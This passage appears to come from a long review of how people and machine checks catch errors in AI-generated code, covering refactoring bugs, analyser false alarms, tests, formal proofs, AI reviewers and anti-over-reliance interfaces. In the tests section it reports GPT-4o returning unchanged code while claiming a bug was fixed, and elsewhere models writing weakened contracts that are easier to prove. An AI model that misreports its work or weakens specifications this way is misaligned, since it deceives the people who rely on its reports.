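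In the last test, agents had to rename six functions, each used in two to six files. With text search, they passed every time. With the language server, they passed 67% of the time if it returned only locations, and 83% if it also returned the lines around each one. (According to the abstract, three-quarters of the location-only renames failed, but the results table shows a third.) With both versions of the language server, agents left the rename of `default_hooks` incomplete because the name also appeared in a comment, which isn't a reference.

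The agents used the language server to find references and then edited the files themselves, without using its rename command, so these failures don't measure how well a language server renames things. The test also favoured text search, because it searched the files for the old name and counted a comment that still contained it as a failure, even if the program ran correctly.

An old name in a comment is a small nuisance to a person, but one in a string can matter more. If a settings file tells the nightly program to run the function `"get_customers"`, renaming the function will break the program. A programmer can catch this by searching for the old name after the rename, which takes a few seconds if the name is distinctive.

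Returning each line of code along with its location cut the number of files an agent opened from 15.2 per task to 3.2. People may benefit in the same way from editors that display the line beside each reference. But the study tested only AI agents, on a handful of tasks in three small projects, so it doesn't show whether a person given a list of 14 references would check them all or stop after five.

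### Refactorings that change what the program does

Renaming is the simplest kind of refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Editors can also do more complicated refactorings, such as "extract method", which moves a few lines into their own function. Editors follow fixed rules when they refactor, but those rules can be wrong.

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe a bug in the Java editor IntelliJ IDEA. With different names and values to make it easier to follow, the original code looks like this:

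```java
String[] orders = {};
boolean hasOrders = false;
if (hasOrders)
    System.out.println(orders[0]);
else
    System.out.println("No orders");
```

The list of orders is empty, so the program prints "No orders" and never tries to read the first one. If the programmer extracts the last four lines into a new method with an option called "Fold parameters" switched on, the editor produces this:

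```java
String[] orders = {};
boolean hasOrders = false;
printFirst(hasOrders, orders[0]);
```

The new method contains the same test as before:

```java
void printFirst(boolean hasOrders, String first) {
    if (hasOrders)
        System.out.println(first);
    else
        System.out.println("No orders");
}
```

Java evaluates a method's arguments before calling the method, so it tries to read `orders[0]` from an empty list, and the program crashes before the test can prevent it. All the names exist, the types are right and the code compiles. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand from the first bug report what had changed.

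Researchers collected 226 reported refactoring bugs from three Java editors: 89 from NetBeans, 73 from Eclipse and 64 from IntelliJ. In 185 of them (82%), the resulting code did not compile, so the programmer would find out almost immediately. In the other 41 (18%), the code compiled but behaved differently. These figures don't show how often refactorings go wrong, because they don't include successful ones. The true share of bugs that change behavior without a compile error may also be higher than 18%, because people report only the bugs they notice.

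Python gives a refactoring tool less information to work with. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested Rope, a refactoring library, on a Python project. In one case, Rope renamed a method from `__lt__` to `compare` and updated every mention of the name. But Python calls `__lt__` whenever a program compares two objects with `<`. The comparison doesn't contain that name, so Rope didn't change it, and the program stopped with an error when it reached that line.

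The tests exposed 29 bugs in 1,152 attempts, and some of the bugs also affected the editors PyCharm and PyDev. New type errors appeared in 480 attempts. This failure rate is far higher than in everyday use, because 316 of the failures came from tests that used Python's reserved words as new names, which a programmer would hardly ever do.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) looked for refactorings that leave the program running but change its behaviour. In one example, a special kind of list had its own `extend` method, which converted each piece of text into a `Word` object before adding it. Rope should have replaced calls to the method with the code inside it, but it deleted the method and left a call in place. Python then used the `extend` method of ordinary lists, which adds the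 text without converting it. The program ran without crashing or showing a warning. The researchers reported 13 such bugs, and developers accepted 12 of them.

A fixed rule fails in the same way each time, so the tool's developers can reproduce a bug from a few lines of code and fix it for everyone. But this doesn't help the first programmer to encounter the bug, who may have stopped reading the changes after hundreds of renames without a problem.

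### Warnings that turn out to be false

Some programs that follow fixed rules leave their users a lot to check. A static analyser looks for likely bugs without running the code. Suppose a function divides a total by the number of orders, and the rest of the program calls it only for customers with at least one order. If the analyser can't establish this from the code, it may warn that the function could divide by zero. The programmer then has to trace every call to find out that the warning is false.

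Designers often accept such false alarms because a tool that gave fewer warnings would miss real bugs. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 warnings about three common types of bug from an analyser at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Of these warnings, 328 (76%) were false. Developers said in interviews that each warning took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect.

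At that rate, checking all 433 would take between 72 and 144 hours and find 105 real bugs, or about 41 to 82 minutes per bug. This is worth doing if the average bug would later cost the company more than that much of a developer's time, as a crash in a payment system would. These times are based on developers' estimates, not measurements.

A programmer can check a definition lookup in seconds by opening the definition, but may need 20 minutes to confirm a warning about division by zero. Both results come from fixed rules and are repeatable, but checking the warning requires reasoning about how the program runs. Programmers can check most of a language server's own error messages by looking at the code. However, many editors display an analyser's warnings beside those messages, so a misspelt name and a doubtful guess may be underlined in much the same way.

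False alarms also affect how people treat real warnings. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a review of research on analysers that look for security problems, reports that more than two-thirds of the papers named false alarms as a recurring problem, and notes that the time wasted on them can make developers trust the tool less. That can lead to under-reliance, since a developer who has dismissed nine false warnings may dismiss the tenth warning without reading it.

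The most common remedy in the review is for a developer to inspect each warning and list the false ones for the tool to ignore. This saves time on later runs, but if someone later calls the division function for a customer with no orders, the tool may not show a warning that has become correct.

A language model can do some of the sorting. Du and colleagues found that combining one with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. The methods they tested took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds per warning, far less than a person would. But if developers no longer look at the removed warnings, they will miss any real bugs among them.

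## Attaching machine checks to generated code

An editor can run a model's suggestion through a language server before the programmer sees it, and tests and proofs can run first too. Each check lowers *q*, the chance that the output reaching a person contains an error. The remaining errors are the ones these checks couldn't detect, and they may be harder for a person to detect too.

### Filtering suggestions

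*Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for Microsoft's IntelliCode in which static analysis lists the names that are valid at the cursor and the model only ranks them. The right name was among the top five 90% of the time. The programmer doesn't have to check whether a suggested name exists, but each completion adds only one name.

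A tool that suggests whole lines of code has to generate each line before checking it. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) reports that about 8% of its model's suggestions in the language Go did not compile, and that an automatic check removed 80% of these. That leaves compile errors in about 1.7% of the suggestions programmers saw. Google Research limited the whole process to less than a tenth of a second so that programmers would hardly notice the delay.

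In the six weeks after Google added the check, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.3 in languages without it. Overall, developers accepted 25% to 34% of suggestions. Removing suggestions can't directly explain much of the rise. In Go, the check removed 6.4% of suggestions, which would raise the acceptance rate by only about 7% even if programmers would have rejected all of them. Google Research thinks people came to trust the suggestions more, though the languages may have differed in other ways. More trust is useful if people stop rechecking names, but they may also become less careful about lines that compile but do the wrong thing.

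JetBrains, which makes code editors, filters much more heavily. Its cloud-based completion displays only a third of the suggestions that still fit the code when they arrive, and programmers accept about 30% of those shown, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). JetBrains says in *AI Code Completion* (2025) that it raised acceptance and reduced cancellations without retraining the model that writes the code. Hiding unwanted suggestions saves programmers reading time, but a filter that learns from what they accept will also let through wrong lines that look right.

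### Ruling out type errors as the model writes

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes this process formally. In type-constrained generation, before picking a token, the software removes every token that could not lead to code with valid types.

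Suppose the model has written `customer.` and gives a 60% probability to `signedup`, which doesn't exist, 30% to `signed_up` and 10% to `last_order`. (Real tokens are often only part of a name.) Once the software removes `signedup`, the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The correct name, `signed_up`, becomes much more likely, but so does `last_order`, a mistake the compiler won't catch.

It is hard to decide whether a half-written line can still become valid. Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a program called a prefix automaton that decides this for TypeScript. It more than halved compilation errors across a range of models. The code also worked correctly more often, so any increase in mistakes like `last_order` was smaller than the drop in other mistakes.

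### Giving agents a language server

A coding agent can run the compiler itself, read the errors and try again, so many type errors never reach the user. It can also use a language server to look up definitions, references and callers in a project. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, gave agents these lookup tools and tested them on a standard set of bugs and feature requests from real Python projects. The model MiniMax-M2.1 solved 70.4% of the tasks with the tools and 68.4% without them, and took 77 steps on average instead of 82. GLM-4.7 solved 67.6% with the tools and 66.2% without them.

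Song and colleagues also trained their own model to use the tools. The trained model read 23.7% fewer tokens and took 17.5% fewer steps, but solved slightly fewer tasks (61.0% instead of 61.4%). Some of the reduction came from the extra training rather than the language server.

Xu found that a language server usually increased the number of tokens an agent used, and that every model kept using text search when the language server was merely available. The two results may differ because agents need training to use these tools well. Either way, the reviewer gains little directly. An agent that looks up every use of `get_customers` is more likely to notice the nightly program, but the reviewer can't assume that the agent did this.

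### Tests, and who writes them

A test can catch mistakes that a compiler can't, such as `last_n` returning the whole list when *n* is 0. A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one input, so its value depends on who chose the input and who set the expected result.

Tests that people wrote before the change are at least independent of the model, but they may not cover the change, and tests that don't cover a bug will pass whether or not it is fixed. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with versions by three models, then ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed for 124 changes, the most of the three models. The researchers also inspected the code by hand and found mistakes that the tests had missed. In one case, GPT-4o had returned the old code unchanged with a claim that the bug was fixed.

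An agent can write new tests, but it may build its own mistake into them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this using faulty solutions that five models had written to programming exercises. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

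Models that saw both the description and the code did barely better than models that saw only the code, which suggests they took their expected results from the code. Writing more tests didn't fix this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with a method that had it review its own tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but it caught fewer faults. The researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose and used mostly small models, so a good model would probably exceed both detection rates on ordinary bugs.

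*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty Java program that uses `equals` to compare a `String` with a `StringBuilder`, another type that holds text. The comparison always returns false, even when the text is identical. Given this code, the model treated false as the intended result and wrote a test that passes only if the result is false. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. The percentage of bugs caught could be higher, because one such test is enough to expose a bug.

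It makes sense to ask for tests in a new conversation, before showing the model any code, and then to read the expected results. It is easier to see that `last_n([10, 20], 0)` should return an empty list than to work out what −0 does in a slice. But the same model may misunderstand the task description in the same way both times, and then the wrong code will pass the tests.

### What a proof settles

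A proof can cover every input that the specification allows. The specification usually includes a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. Together they are called a contract. A proof checker uses fixed rules to verify that the code meets the contract. If the check passes, the user doesn't need to read the code to know this, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

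The contract for `last_n` could require that, for any *n* of 0 or more, the result is the end of `items` and contains min(*n*, length of `items`) items. The faulty version would fail because it returns too many items when *n* is 0. But if the programmer forgets the rule about length, the faulty version passes, because the whole list counts as the end of itself. A function that always returns an empty list passes too. The user therefore has to check the contract as carefully as they would otherwise have checked the code.

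Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) mention an Amazon authorization system that took experts four person-years to verify. They tested whether models could reduce this work for C programs, using a verifier called VeriFast. They gave the models 303 existing functions, each with a description of what it should do, and asked them to add the annotations VeriFast needs to complete a proof. A 16-line function that adds an item to a list needs 34 lines of annotations.

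The table shows how often VeriFast accepted the result:

| Description of the intended behaviour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% |
| As a formal contract | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| As a formal contract with extra details VeriFast needs | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% |

Of 2,727 outputs, 855 (31.4%) passed. When the description was in English, the models wrote a contract weaker than the description in 114 of 909 outputs. This happened in only 2 of 1,818 outputs when they started from a formal contract. Even a successful proof of a weakened contract establishes less than the user asked for.

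### The best current results

The 31.4% is a poor guide to what models can do now, because the three models are old and each had one attempt per function. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, in which agents running Anthropic's Fable 5 divide a proof into parts and work on them in parallel. The proofs are in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 tasks in VERINA, a test of code verification, and 597 of 600 in another test, NTP4VC. VERINA's creators reported a best result of 4.9% in 2025, though a system from the company Harmonic settled 96.8% of the tasks the same year.

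The researchers then made a harder test from Rust solutions to programming puzzles, in which proofs have to handle details such as numbers too large for fixed-size integers. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. When it fails, the user doesn't learn whether the code is wrong or the proof is just difficult.

Agents can also write larger verified programs. On *Vero* (2026), a test of writing both the code and the proofs for whole projects, the best system fully solved 27 of 43. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

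The harder Rust test sets each statement to be proved before the prover starts, so the prover can't replace it with an easier one. An ordinary user who asks a model for verified code may also let it write the contract, and the model could then write one that is easier to prove.

### Verified code with a bad contract

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier system for producing verified code, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier, Dafny, accepted 99.1% of its solutions to a set of simple exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, so Dafny had confirmed, for example, that the program would eventually stop, but no general rule about its answer. The examples in the system's prompt had no postconditions either, so the model was following instructions. In the researchers' own system, every verified program had to refer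 to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined contracts that models had written for Rust programs. One program was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection. The contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the program could return [9] and still satisfy the contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three of the researchers' contract checks without a warning. Some warnings were probably false, because a check also gives a warning when it fails to find a proof.

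*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) proposes a language that automatically rejects many incomplete specifications. The programmer writes only the specification, a model writes the code and proofs, and Dafny checks them. To get a function that finds the largest number in a list, the programmer writes three conditions: the list must have at least one item, the result must be in the list, and no item may be larger than the result. The model must prove that its code satisfies these conditions and that there is exactly one valid result for every non-empty list. If the programmer forgets to require that the result be in the list, both 7 and 8 are valid results for [5, 3, 7], so the proof of uniqueness fails and the compiler rejects the program.

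The same rule would catch the forgotten line in the shortest-list contract. It would also reject the correct version until the programmer says which list to return when two tie for shortest. That is extra work, but it may raise a question the programmer hadn't considered. The rule can't catch a specification that is complete but wrong. If the programmer writes "smaller" instead of "larger" in the last condition, there is still exactly one valid result, and the model will correctly prove that its code returns the smallest number.

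Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents make a program faster and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. The user then only needs to know that the old program was correct, which years of use may have shown.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can find problems that no test or specification covers. But it doesn't prove anything, so someone has to check its comments. It may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

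AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that a person later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, at about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. The reviewers did worse when the bug was not visible in the diff. Such bugs were more common in two large private projects at one company, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. The test doesn't count false alarms or bugs that nobody has found yet.

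Zietsman (2026) planted bugs to see what happens when a reviewer can't infer the correct rule from the code. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. It did less well on code that broke the conventions of a particular industry. For example, it never found the bug in a function that estimated interest rates with a sensible method other than the one bond traders use. In the first version of the experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, but Zietsman removed them because they gave the reviewer a specification to compare the code with.

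In a third experiment, four reviewers each examined five more functions five times. The table shows how many times out of five they found the bug:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
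| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel code had swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude's output gave the swapped values as the official rule. Gemini found the mistake every time, so a reviewer model from another company can help, but not with a rule that none of the models can state correctly.

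Pre-written tests caught every bug, but the comparison was unfair because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. With so few functions, the detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. The experiments do show that the same reviewer can catch every bug of one kind and be useless on another, and that the user can't tell from the review which kind they have.

### When the AI review replaces the human one

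Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. People had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the AI caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1% of the total. This assumes that people would have found the same bugs if they had seen the AI's comments.

Reviewers might not look for problems that the tool didn't flag. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, one respondent worried that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when they missed events that the flight aid failed to announce. Yang and colleagues and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cite an experiment in which reviewers who received AI comments found a larger number of minor problems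 but not of serious ones. Yang and colleagues add that the comments redirected the reviewers' attention and did not save time.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 40 of 100 bugs. A person working alone would catch 50, including 30 that the AI misses, so together they could catch 70. If the person only reads the AI's comments, they catch 40 together, fewer than the person would catch alone. If the AI catches 72, the two do better than the person alone even if the person adds nothing, but they still miss the bugs that only the person would have found.

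### Checking the specification itself

A machine can help people find mistakes in a specification. Wang and colleagues had one run the postcondition on examples and report any wrong answer that the postcondition would allow. Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same requirement in several ways, because the compiler will reject the program if the statements contradict each other.

Even reference specifications can be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the models' contracts with 762 reference contracts, then examined 61 of the references that seemed suspicious. They judged that 36 of these probably had defects. When they restored a missing guarantee in one of them, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison were equivalent to it.

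These methods can find contradictions, gaps and wrong outputs on examples that someone thought of, but they can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as leaving the company's test accounts out of the customer list. A function that returns everyone who signed up in the last 30 days could pass well-chosen tests, a proof and two AI reviews and still include those accounts.

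## Interfaces and incentives that change how people check

A person still has to notice problems such as the forgotten test accounts. Researchers have tried to help by changing what people see while they check or giving them better reasons to check.

Cutting over-reliance doesn't by itself make a method useful. Removing the "Accept" button would cut over-reliance to zero, but it would also stop people from accepting right outputs. A useful method lowers *f*, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, without lowering *h*, the share of right outputs they accept, so much that they end up worse off. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

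### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who have to think about a problem before they see the AI's answer have something to compare it with. Researchers call designs that force such a pause cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. One design made them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

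The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, the results were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses led people to reject suggestions and also to find the right ingredient more often. But they still did much worse on these meals than people without the AI.

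Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forced pause and 56% without one. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with a pause and 72% without. The pause seems to have kept people from using some good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues also noted this drawback in their maze paper.

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the dislike was fairly mild. People rated the systems with pauses as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system frequently were not significantly lower.

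They might have been less patient after a week. Copilot displayed a suggestion about every 15 seconds in the study by Mozannar and colleagues, so a 30-second wait for each would be impractical. Writing your own version first would also defeat the purpose of asking for code. A pause makes more sense for a pull request. Before opening the `get_customers` diff, for example, a reviewer could list the programs the change might affect, and might think of the nightly one.

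Forced pauses don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of pause failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to reviewing an agent's work. In the summer of 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second chose its most important step and considered what would happen if that step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

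People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the "what if" questions (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The abstract nonetheless says that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, implies that questions about assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half. But it also implies that people did better on the faulty plans, while the raw results show them doing worse, so the researchers may have accidentally swapped right and wrong in the data. Whatever the explanation, this experiment is poor evidence that either kind of question helps people find errors.

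### Warnings and hidden answers

Showing people a warning adds much less time than making them pause. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that had been chosen to be wrong about half the time, and answered again.

One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A third saw an argument for the answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

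| | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% |

With plain advice, people followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. Highlighting words and leaving out the answer each made people reject more bad advice, but people also followed less of the good advice. This drop was not statistically significant in either group, but it is what we would expect if people had simply become more reluctant to accept advice.

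Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed (p = 0.04). But this evidence is weak because each person answered only two of these questions and the researchers tested several measures.

The reminder did not bring the same improvement in a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. The word "Verify" beside every directive made no measurable difference to the students in Skitka's study.

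### Marking the code that needs editing

Highlighting could save a programmer time by showing where to look, but only if it marks the code most likely to be wrong. The easiest tokens to highlight are those the model gave a low probability, which often occur where several choices would be fine. In `last_n`, a model might split its probability between `items` and `values` as a name but give `-n` a very high probability because that slice is so common. The highlighting would then mark a harmless name and miss the bug in `-n`.

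The models' probabilities were more useful in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where they measured confidence in a whole answer. The probability of a single token also depends on how many other ways there are to write the same thing.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To find those tokens, they had six programmers correct each of the AI's programs and marked whatever at least four of them had changed. Then 30 other programmers corrected three programs each, with a different kind of highlighting for each program:

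| Highlighting | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% |
| Least probable tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% |
| Tokens most likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% |

People were significantly faster with predicted edits than with token probabilities, but the differences in tests passed were not significant. The study therefore supports faster correction but provides only weak evidence of better detection.

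One program, which converted numbers to base 7, added an extra 0 to every result. Highlighting based on token probabilities marked ordinary words such as `if` and `return`, while highlighting based on predicted edits marked only the 0. Deleting the 0 made the program pass the tests, but it still failed in a rarer case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw the 0 highlighted submitted that version, as did two of the 11 who saw no highlighting. These groups are too small to compare, but the three submissions show how someone could fix a highlighted error and miss one that isn't highlighted.

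The predicted edits also had an unfair advantage because they came from people who had already fixed the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code and would probably do worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance.

### Showing a program's values as it changes

Suppose a function should return the most common pair of letters in a word, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. For `banana` it should return `an`, because `an` and `na` both appear twice. An AI's version that returns `na` looks plausible if you see only the result. A live programming editor displays the value of each variable beside the code and updates it after every edit, so you would also see these counts:

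```python
{"ba": 1, "an": 2, "na": 2}
```

The tie is now much easier to notice. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, mostly students, a task like this one and another about a table of data, with five AI suggestions for each. Eight people saw live values, and the other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

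In the letter task, where all five suggestions were wrong, three people without live values submitted wrong code without noticing. One of them had relied on an incorrect comment that the code handled ties alphabetically. In the data task, three people without live values ran out of time before they finished checking. Nobody with live values failed in either way.

Live values are promising because they help people see what is wrong, rather than only discouraging them from accepting code. But with so few participants, the difference was not significant for either task (p = 0.206). People with live values also reported less mental effort and frustration on the data task, but not on the letter task.

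The method needs a complete, runnable program and someone to supply the inputs. If the programmer tries `last_n` only with *n* = 3, every value on the screen will be correct.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If an AI system could identify which of its predictions were likely to be wrong, it could withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and decided which conditions to treat.

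The clinicians worked without AI on the first three cases. On the other six, some saw all of the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers the predictions that the researchers had selected for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Conditions left untreated | Unnecessary treatments |
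|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The second-to-last column is a share of the conditions that were present, and the last column is a share of those that were absent. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did alone. In this setting, a missed condition may do more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

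Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it. Or the predictions that remained visible may have drawn their attention away from the conditions on which the AI deferred. For example, if the AI reports heart failure and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may treat the heart failure and stop there. The rate of missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers did not test this difference.

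The results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would have to guess which predictions to withhold, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones. The paper also compares each group with clinicians working alone and does not directly test the rise from 50% to 55%.

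### Showing fewer suggestions

Code editors can also withhold suggestions, usually because the programmer seems unlikely to want them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes two models that JetBrains uses for this, one to decide whether to request a suggestion and the other to decide whether to display it.

JetBrains tested the second model by switching it on for some users and off for others. The model raised the acceptance rate by 46.5% in Java, 32.9% in Python and 47.6% in Kotlin, relative to the rate without it. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, but these falls were not statistically significant.

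A rise of that size can happen without anyone checking more carefully. Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30. If the editor hides 30 that the programmer would have rejected, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to about 43%, a relative increase of 43%, but the same code enters the project. The programmer has less to read, but the study did not measure whether the accepted code was correct, so it can't show whether people caught more errors.

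### Accountability and training

People may check more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. If colleagues will do most of the debugging, a programmer benefits less from reading the code carefully than the team does. Making the programmer responsible for all the debugging would remove that gap.

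Holding programmers accountable doesn't teach them what to look for, though. A programmer who has never heard of the trick with `..` will probably miss it, however much trouble that would cause them. If a team traces only the bad code that people accept, those people may also start rejecting good code to be safe. Paying people for accuracy gives them a similar motive, and it had mixed effects in the experiments described earlier.

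Training could help people recognise errors or judge how likely they are. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving the public simple summaries of how well models perform, since few people know what a benchmark score of 85% means for their own questions. But knowing more about AI is different from catching its mistakes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.22 against 51.44), but not significantly higher on the items about recognising AI persuasion. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

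Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether people keep checking once a method becomes familiar. A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), tested 67 people three times over four weeks. Talking to a chatbot about news stories helped them judge those stories, but did not make them better at judging new ones alone in the long run. They were checking news, not the chatbot's own output, so the result is only a reason to doubt that good habits will form without further help.

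### Planting errors on purpose

A team could plant errors in the output that people review, so that errors stay common enough that reviewers expect them, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Hutchison and colleagues planted errors in Clover to measure students' attention, but did not test whether the planted errors improved it.

A team can estimate *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, they may be missing about 40% of the real errors too. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Reviewers also spend time on the planted errors, and before the code reaches users, someone has to remove any they missed.
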